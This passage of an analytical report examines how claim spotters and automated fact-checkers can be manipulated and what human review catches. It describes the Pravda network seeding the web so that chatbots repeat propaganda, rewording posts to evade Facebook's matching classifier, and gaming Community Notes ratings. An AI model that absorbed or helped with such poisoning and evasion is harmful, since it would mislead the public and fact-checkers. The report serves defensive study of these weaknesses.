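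ISD recommends publicising the campaign's material only if real people engage with it, if the tactics change, or if large datasets reveal patterns that help to detect it. A claim spotter could help by showing the size of a claim's audience beside its score. But the operators also fake engagement, and some of their TikTok accounts had more likes than views. The tool would need to count shares by accounts there is reason to trust, which is harder than using the totals a platform displays.

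### Edited copies of debunked posts on Facebook

The closest documented case to evasion comes from Facebook, which used software to find copies of posts that its fact-checking partners had rated false. It put warning labels on the copies and showed them to fewer people. In October 2020, the campaign group Avaaz reported in *How Facebook's AI is failing American voters ahead of Election Day* that small changes were often enough to avoid a label, such as cropping the image, changing the background or typing out the text.

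Avaaz examined 1,776 posts containing claims that Facebook's partners had found false or misleading between October 2019 and early August 2020. KPBS (2020), an American public broadcaster, reported that 738 of them, or 42%, had no label. Using data from CrowdTangle, a Facebook-owned research tool, Avaaz estimated that people had viewed the unlabeled posts 142 million times.

Avaaz gave Facebook the evidence on 1 October. Six days later, Facebook had labelled 4% of the posts and about 3% had disappeared, leaving 93% unlabelled. In VICE News' *How Facebook Allows Misinformation to Spread Even After It's Flagged*, Facebook said the findings did not accurately reflect its actions. But Columbia Journalism Review found the same weakness with a meme about the murder of a teenager in Chicago. It found 23 instances of the meme, and Facebook's software had failed to recognise other versions after the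 Associated Press fact-checked the claim.

In this case, a classifier was the barrier between a false post and its audience, although it measured similarity, not check-worthiness. It is less clear whether people were deliberately trying to fool it, since someone who types out a meme may only want to repeat it. But Avaaz found 119 pages that had each posted misinformation at least three times in a year, and 46 of them had shared unlabelled versions of debunked posts. Such pages have a motive to evade the classifier, because Meta, Facebook's owner, restricts repeat offenders' reach and stops them from earning money. They also have a simple form of label-only access, because they can post an altered copy and see whether a label appears.

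Some of the missed copies may reflect policy rather than technical failure. Meta's *How fact-checking works*, updated in April 2025, explains that the company labels posts identical or nearly identical to one a fact-checker has rated, but generally not posts that make a similar claim in different words. Meta's reason is that a small change in phrasing can make a false claim true. Laboratory attacks have the same problem, as when a changed date in BODEGA made a true claim false. Avaaz wanted Facebook to label every variation of a false claim, which would catch more evasion but would sometimes put a warning on a true statement.

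Meta's software labels posts automatically, so its mistakes are public. A newsroom's matching tool can match claims more loosely because it only suggests earlier fact-checks, and a person can quickly reject a bad match.

Avaaz's study would be hard to repeat today because Meta shut down CrowdTangle in 2024. With less access to data, outsiders would find fewer cases even if evasion became more common.

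### The Pravda network

The pro-Kremlin Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat, consists of about 150 websites that mostly republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* puts the network's output in 2024 at more than 3.6 million articles, or nearly 10,000 a day. A system that searches the web for evidence might retrieve these articles.

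The network seems to be intended for few human readers. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that it appeared to be aimed at influencing chatbots, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The group calls this LLM grooming, which means publishing false material so that large language models will learn it in training. This is a form of data poisoning. The same pages can also serve as planted evidence when a chatbot searches the web to answer a question.

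Researchers disagree about how well LLM grooming, the practice of seeding the web with propaganda so that chatbots repeat it, works. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, warned about it in March 2025. Three later studies tested the idea in different ways: *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (Global Disinformation Index, 2026) and *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026).

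| Study | What the chatbots answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Prompts about false claims from the network | 33% of answers repeated a false claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 13 prompts, giving 416 answers from four chatbots | 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site |
| GDI, October 2026 | Questions with little or no mainstream coverage, giving 256 relevant answers from two models | About 70% repeated a false or contested claim |
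| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 questions from propaganda and ordinary news, giving nearly 90,000 answers from five models | Fewer than 10% aligned with Kremlin narratives |

Part of the difference comes from how the studies counted. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for counting an answer as repeating a claim even when it identified the claim as disinformation. GDI's 70% also includes answers that attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry and warned that it was unconfirmed. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Mistral Large presented it as true in 48%, or about 34% of all relevant answers, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28%, or about 20% of all relevant answers.

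The choice of questions probably matters more. All but three of Alyukov and colleagues' prompts concerned very specific claims, and all 34 answers that cited a Pravda site came from those prompts. The team therefore attributes the citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so that a chatbot's search may return only Pravda pages.

Data voids and deliberate manipulation are compatible explanations, though. A propagandist could publish thousands of pages to become the only source on thousands of obscure subjects. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone can create a void artificially. Their prompts can show when the pages appear in answers, but not why the network published them.

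For ordinary chatbot users, Greene and Shapiro's result is the most informative because it covers far more questions, including general ones about Ukraine. But a fact-checking system deals with new and unusual claims, and if an event was invented, there is no honest coverage of it to find. GDI asked, for example, whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Russian state media had announced the capture, but GDI says it hadn't happened, so mainstream outlets had nothing to report. Mistral answered the question eight times, and its answers ranged from saying there was no evidence to stating the capture as fact.

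A fact-checking system would therefore face questions like GDI's more often than most people do. However, GDI tested only two general models and deliberately chose difficult questions. A specialised system that gives a verdict only when it has two independent sources might do much better.

GDI also tested a defence by giving Claude a list of 191 websites to exclude from its searches. Those sites turned up in 30 of 34 matched answers without the list and in only one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim barely differed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), though the test was too small to detect a modest effect. Blocking known sites is easy but doesn't supply the missing evidence, and the results may have been similar because other sites had repeated the same claims.

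Some of Operation Overload's emails to newsrooms also linked to sites in the Pravda network, so a fact-checker who followed the link would find an article that appeared to support the story. An automated system might retrieve the same article without being sent a link.

A claim spotter that only scores sentences is not exposed to this.

### Community Notes

Meta is replacing its professional fact-checks in the United States with Community Notes, a system X already uses. On X, volunteers write notes to correct or explain posts, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagreed in past ratings find it helpful.

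An attacker would therefore target the ratings, and rewording a claim to fool a text classifier would achieve little. To get a misleading note published, a group would need accounts with voting histories on both sides of an argument. Blocking a good note should be easier, since the group only has to make it look as though one side objects. ClaimBuster's labelling rule has the same imbalance.

In 2025, X opened an interface that lets outside developers' AI programs write Community Notes, although people still decide which ones appear. This is the part of the system that most resembles a public claim-spotting API. Someone could flood it with plausible drafts to use up volunteers' time, or submit several versions of a misleading note to learn which kind volunteers accept. Each attempt needs human ratings, so this feedback arrives much more slowly than a check-worthiness score would.

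There is little public evidence that anyone has done either. X publishes its notes and ratings under pseudonyms, so outside researchers can look for manipulation by searching for accounts that repeatedly vote together. Such a pattern would not prove manipulation, since honest people who share an opinion also vote together. Nobody outside ClaimBuster or Full Fact can search their query logs for similar patterns.

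### Fact-checking organisations in 2026

The organisations that these campaigns target have less money than they did two years ago. The Duke Reporters' Lab counted 437 active fact-checking projects on 1 June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024 (Ryan, 2026, *2026 census*). Ten projects started in 2025 and more than 30 stopped, though the total is still more than twice what it was in 2016. One of the losses was the Washington Post's Fact Checker column, which had run for almost 20 years. The Post had received Duke's daily email of ClaimBuster's results.

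Meta's decision to end its American fact-checking programme, announced in January 2025, has made funding harder to find. The programme had paid professionals to rate posts, and Meta continued to work with fact-checkers elsewhere. Nearly 160 projects worldwide were taking part at the time. In an International Fact-Checking Network survey released that March, participating organisations reported getting an average of about 45% of their revenue from Meta. Logically Facts, based in Ireland, stopped publishing in 2025 after losing its income from Meta and TikTok.

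In a more recent survey of more than 100 fact-checkers by the network, three-quarters described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis, and more than a third had cut staff in the previous year. Angie Drobnic Holan, the network's director, told its 2026 conference that AI-generated summaries were also undercutting fact-checkers' business models (Jacobson, 2026, *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*).

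Staff cuts make a ranked list easier to manipulate. If a team that could read ten claims a day can now read only six, an attacker needs three fake claims instead of seven to push the fourth-ranked claim out of view. Evasion also gets easier, because a claim's score doesn't have to drop as far to fall below sixth place as to fall below tenth. A smaller team may also depend more on the software to find claims and have nobody to spare to check what it missed.

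The same shortage affects defences. Sharing warnings about suspicious emails costs very little, and a programmer only has to set up the grouping of duplicates once. But retraining a model against new attacks or watching API traffic requires regular work, and an organisation that is laying off reporters is unlikely to hire someone to do it. Developers whose tools serve many newsrooms can spread this expense, but they depend partly on the same shrinking customers and donors.

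Fact-checkers also have reason to worry about who can see their queries. Almost two-thirds of the organisations in the recent survey had been harassed, and about 30% had faced pressure or interference from governments. Radojević warned that months of harmless emails like Operation Overload's could lead staff to click on one that installs spyware. An intruder could then read a newsroom's searches without attacking the claim-spotting service.

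Meta's decision to end its American fact-checking programme may have given American pages less reason to disguise their claims. While the programme was running, a Facebook page could lose much of its audience and advertising income if fact-checkers rated its claims false. Those penalties remain in countries where Meta still uses fact-checkers' ratings.

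## Studies of fact-checkers: what human review can catch

A common reply to worries about manipulated claim spotters is that the software only makes suggestions and a person makes the final decision. The fact-checkers interviewed for *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023) want software that helps them find claims, choose which ones to check and gather evidence, but they expect to make the final decision on each claim themselves.

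Fact-checkers make the final decision about what to check, so they can reject the software's bad suggestions, but they can't correct its omissions. A fact-checker can dismiss a statistic about medieval baking in seconds, but can't choose a sales boast that nobody saw because the software ranked it 4,000th. Likewise, readers of ClaimBuster's daily e-mail could ignore a bad suggestion but couldn't tell what the e-mail had left out.

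### Editorial checks come after selection

Newsrooms scrutinise their own work closely once they have chosen a claim, but this does not help with claims that nobody chose. *Show Me the Work* reports interviews with ten fact-checking professionals in 2024. A Polish fact-checker said that everyone on his team has to agree before they publish an article. An American journalist had repeated the fact-check of one story about seven times as it went through new drafts.

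Six of the ten used software to find claims. Most hadn't thought much about how it worked, and they didn't see its mistakes as a serious drawback. The researchers consider claim-finding relatively low-stakes because fact-checkers can compare several tools. Comparing tools helps if they miss different claims, but it helps less when a reworded claim gets past several similar models. Using several tools also costs money, and a Nigerian journalist said his organisation couldn't pay for the premium features of some live-debate tools.

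The same journalist watched which sentences Full Fact's debate tool flagged and, from that alone, guessed that it picked out words such as "highest" and "lowest", and sentences with figures. Anyone else who could see the output could have made the same guess without sending a query.

Some fact-checkers find most of their claims through monitoring or fact-checking tools. Liu, Gwizdka and Lease (2024), in *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness*, asked 16 professional fact-checkers what share of the claims they checked came from these tools. Two said almost all, eight said 60% to 90%, and six said 40% to 60%. The researchers had sought out organisations likely to use such tools, so these shares are probably higher than in the profession as a whole.

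If one fact-checking organisation misses a claim, another probably won't check it either. *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) cites a study in which only 6.5% of claims matched between the American fact-checkers Snopes and PolitiFact from 2016 to 2022.

### People who read everything

*Towards Automated Factchecking* (Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that showed fact-checkers at Full Fact a live television transcript with the claims in bold. Most staff could skim the bold text, but Full Fact still had designated people watch the whole programme or read the whole transcript, because the model missed about one claim in five in tests.

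In four live sessions, the model flagged every claim that fact-checkers highlighted by hand. But the fact-checkers were reading a transcript with the model's choices already in bold, which may have guided their attention. A fairer test would give some of them a transcript without the bolding.

One fact-checker said of the tool, "I no longer have to read the whole transcript, just the highlighted bits." Others began to skim transcripts outside their own subjects, which they had never had time to read. If the tool misses a claim in those transcripts, the newsroom is no worse off than it was without it. The risk is greater where the tool replaces someone who used to read everything.

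### Should software judge importance?

Konstantinovskiy and colleagues, who worked with Full Fact's fact-checkers, objected to scoring claims by importance because importance is subjective, depends on context and keeps changing. Claims about the European Union, for example, became much more important in Britain after the 2016 referendum. They therefore designed their model to detect only whether a claim is checkable.

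Their definition of a claim also makes it harder to evade detection by phrasing a claim as a question. ClaimBuster's definition excludes questions, but they told labellers to treat a rhetorical question as the claim it implies, so "Does anyone sell more oat biscuits than we do?" would count.

But people also disagree about what is checkable. When only statements about quantities counted as claims, the 80 volunteer labellers reached an agreement of 0.70, where 1 is perfect. Agreement fell to 0.53 when the team added predictions and statements about causes and laws. The team used the broader definition anyway, because fact-checkers cared more about not missing claims. That definition left out quotations and voting records, partly because Full Fact seldom wrote about them, so the labels reflect some editorial judgement.

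The main reply to the objection is that there is too much material. In the labelled television transcripts, 804 of 4,777 sentences, or 17%, were claims. If the share were the same in the third of a million sentences that Full Fact now processes on a weekday, removing the non-claims would still leave about 56,000 claims, more than anyone could judge for importance in a day.

*LiveFC* (2024) describes a tool for checking live audio and reports that, in a test with the Danish fact-checkers Tjekdet during the 2024 European Parliament election, it caught important claims that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. A newsroom that gave up ranking for fear of manipulation would miss some of these claims.

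### Ranking by several criteria

Fact-checkers could instead decide what the ranking rewards. Liu and colleagues built a prototype with separate sliders for how verifiable, false, harmful and interesting to the public a claim was likely to be. It calculated each claim's place in the list from

score = *w*₁²*p*₁² + *w*₂²*p*₂² + …,

where *p* is a model's estimated probability that the claim meets a criterion and *w* is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the fact-checker gives to that criterion.

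Suppose the biscuit company falsely says that a recalled biscuit is safe for babies, and the models rate this claim 0.9 for both verifiability and harm. Rewording the claim cuts its verifiability rating to 0.3. If the list uses only verifiability, the claim's score falls from 0.81 to 0.09. With both sliders at full weight, the score falls from 1.62 to 0.90, which is still higher than the 0.85 scored by a routine claim rated 0.7 for verifiability and 0.6 for harm.

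The protection depends on the ratings failing independently. In the prototype, all four models used the same kinds of information about the text and were only about 70% to 75% accurate, so a rewording that fooled one could easily have fooled the others. A criterion that doesn't depend on the wording, such as audience size, would give better protection.

Personal weights also make the list harder for an attacker to predict. One South African participant relied mainly on verifiability, while an Indian participant set harm and public interest to the maximum and used the verifiability slider only once. Wording that hid a claim from the South African participant might have left it near the top of the Indian participant's list.

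The experiment compared the four sliders with a single check-worthiness score, using about 500 old tweets about COVID-19. Each participant finally chose the three claims most worth checking. On average, 2.06 of these had appeared in the first round of searching with the sliders, compared with 1.44 with the single score (p = 0.04). The researchers tested several measures on a small group, so this result could be luck. With the sliders, participants also found fewer different claims between them in that first round (43 compared with 63), which is a drawback if the aim is to have somebody look at claims that the usual ranking hides.

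Liu and colleagues' study gives good reasons to let fact-checkers adjust a ranking. For example, participants found the adjustable ranking more transparent than the tools they used every day. But the researchers didn't test manipulated claims, so the study can't show how much harder adjustment makes evasion.

### Seven professionals and 174 new claims

Newer systems go beyond ranking claims and propose a verdict for a person to review. RealTiCheck, which Arya and colleagues presented in November 2026, uses language models and web search to decide whether the available evidence supports a claim. The researchers hired seven professional fact-checkers for six days to judge 174 claims less than 24 hours old, and compared their verdicts with the system's.

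The operator can choose how much of the evidence must support a claim before RealTiCheck labels it "supported". At a threshold of 75%, the professional fact-checkers agreed with about 88 of every 100 "supported" labels, a precision of 0.88. A threshold of 25% gave a better balance between wrong labels and missed ones, with an F1 of 0.83. Where the fact-checkers all agreed, F1 reached 0.87.

These are good results for claims about which little evidence had yet appeared. But if a newsroom stopped checking claims labelled "supported", nobody would review the ones that professionals had not considered supported, which made up about 12 of every 100 even at the stricter threshold. A person who reads only the top of a ranked list would likewise miss claims that the tool had misjudged.

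In separate tests on existing datasets, using only relevant articles from mainstream news outlets improved the system's F1 by 19.1%. That filter should also exclude many planted pages, but it would leave the system with little evidence about stories that only obscure websites cover.

### When an agent does the whole check

Mike Caulfield has built automated fact-checkers for eight years. His *Manual fact-checking is over* (2026) describes how his AI agent checked 82 photographs from X overnight, unsupervised. One supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying a video game in 2004. The agent found an interview that placed their first meeting around 2009. It also detected Xbox copies of the game on the shelf, although the Xbox edition didn't reach shops until 2005.

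Caulfield calls the results brilliant but says the work still "requires human validation". He predicts that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely automated process that checks claims in batches.

Agents could greatly reduce the number of claims that go unchecked. A newsroom that can run thousands of checks overnight can include claims that a claim spotter ranked low. The limit then becomes the time people have to validate the results. At five minutes each, 82 checks take nearly seven hours to review, so a newsroom with thousands would need another ranked list to decide which ones a person reads.

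The reviewer also sees less of the work than someone who does the check personally, who knows which searches led nowhere and which sources looked unreliable. A finished check includes the sources the agent used, but not necessarily the ones it rejected or never found. If a planted page misled the agent at the start, the explanation may still read well.

Fact-checkers in *Show Me the Work* wanted to know which sources a system had used, how it had reasoned from them, and what it was uncertain about or couldn't find. An agent can save its searches and rejected sources automatically, and a reviewer can repeat a few of the searches to see whether something important is missing.

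### Following wrong advice

Reviewers also have to notice when a fluent explanation is wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers to judge claims with different kinds of help, including explanations written by GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than today's. Of these explanations, 78% gave the right answer. The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly.

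| What people saw | When the AI explanation was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| The AI explanation | 87% | 35% |
| AI arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and the AI explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people did about as well with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), and explanations took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people with no help.

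If the AI is right with probability *a*, the table gives these estimates of how often people will be right:

- with explanations, 0.87*a* + 0.35(1 − *a*);
- with passages, 0.79*a* + 0.54(1 − *a*).

Explanations help people more than passages do when *a* is above about 0.70, and less when it is below. After the rewriting attack by Bethany and colleagues, Verifact was right only about 49% of the time. At that level, people would be right about 60% of the time with explanations and 66% with passages. These estimates are rough, because the claims and systems were different. They may understate the value of passages, since an attack can make the AI wrong about claims that people would otherwise find easy.

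Professionals may be less easily misled than online workers, but they may also gain less from written explanations. *Show Me the Work* cites an experiment in which such explanations helped the public identify false information but didn't help journalists.

### Readers without a newsroom

Anyone can use ClaimBuster, and most members of the public have no editor to question their conclusions. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) studied how 22 participants checked articles based on data. The most common approach, used by 13 of them, was to let the AI make a first assessment and then decide for themselves.

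The human decision added little. The AI correctly identified misleading claims in 12 of 29 cases, and the participants did so in 15. Most of the other cases ended with a misleading claim marked as verified. The AI was right about accurate claims in 44 of 45 cases and the participants in 42, so a user who mostly saw accurate claims would have had little reason to become suspicious.

Offering more fact-checking tools may not prevent overreliance on chatbots. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment with chatbot users, 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but some still relied too heavily on the chatbot. A few checked its answer by asking the same chatbot again.

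People look at evidence when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 members of the public saw an AI verdict on each of eight claims, with two source documents they could open on the same screen. Of these participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies that linked to outside pages, 10% to 28% of people clicked the links.

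Even so, participants accepted 35.7% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 73.4% of the correct ones. Written explanations made people less likely to open both documents every time (about 56% did, compared with 83% of those without an explanation). The explanations didn't measurably change how often people accepted wrong verdicts.

The documents didn't name their sources, and some participants judged reliability by whether a document contained statistics. Someone planting evidence could exploit this by inventing statistics. A public tool should therefore show who published each piece of evidence along with its content.

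### Appeals, corrections and tips

People can object to a published verdict that concerns them. If a fact-checker wrongly calls the biscuit company's sales figures false, the company will complain and can send its accounts. The newsroom can then correct the article and find out whether the software, the evidence or a person caused the mistake.

Appeals don't work for missed claims, because a company that has avoided a fact-check won't ask for one. Its rivals or customers might ask for one if they have somewhere to send the claim. Many fact-checkers already run tip lines, which are especially useful for messages that circulate on private services such as WhatsApp. Flooding campaigns can abuse tip lines too, so staff need to look at who is sending the tips.

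Newsrooms can also use tips to test the claim spotter. When a tip leads to a published fact-check, they can look up the score the software gave the original sentence. A series of important claims with low scores would reveal a weakness, particularly if they came from the same organisation. But this test would cover only claims that somebody had noticed.

### Random checks of low-scored sentences

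To estimate how many claims the software misses, somebody has to read a random sample of the sentences it rejected. Suppose a newsroom reads 300 of them and finds none that it should have checked. If a fraction *m* of all the rejected sentences should have been checked, the probability of that result is (1 − *m*)^300. This is 5% when *m* is about 1%, so the newsroom can be 95% confident that *m* is no higher than about 1%.

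A rate of 1% sounds low, but it would mean 1,000 missed claims among 100,000 rejected sentences. Larger samples give a tighter limit:

| Sentences read, with no misses found | Highest plausible miss rate | Possible misses among 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

At ten seconds each, 300 sentences take 50 minutes to review and 3,000 take more than eight hours. A small newsroom could review 300 every week, but probably not 3,000. The reviewers shouldn't see the scores, and the sample should include some high-scored sentences. Otherwise, reviewers may start to assume that nothing in the sample matters.

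Random checks are much better at measuring ordinary errors than at catching a particular attacker. If a company hides one claim among 100,000 sentences, a random sample of 300 sentences has a 0.3% chance of including it. Even if the company hid a new claim every working day for a year and the newsroom took a new sample each day, the chance of finding at least one would be about 53%.

The newsroom can improve those odds by reading more of the material where a missed claim would do the most harm. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 sentences come from the most widely watched programmes, and the newsroom takes 200 of its 300 sampled sentences from these. A claim hidden there would have a 10% chance of being in the day's sample. If the company hid one every day, the newsroom would have a 65% chance of finding at least one within two working weeks. The newsroom would have to calculate the miss rate for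 this group separately.

Sampling by speaker would be more direct, but Konstantinovskiy and colleagues say that Full Fact ignores speakers' identities when it selects claims, to stay impartial. Sampling by programme or audience size avoids that problem, and an attacker can't change either by rewording a sentence. For a major debate of about 1,500 sentences, the newsroom doesn't need to sample, because one person can read the whole transcript in an evening.
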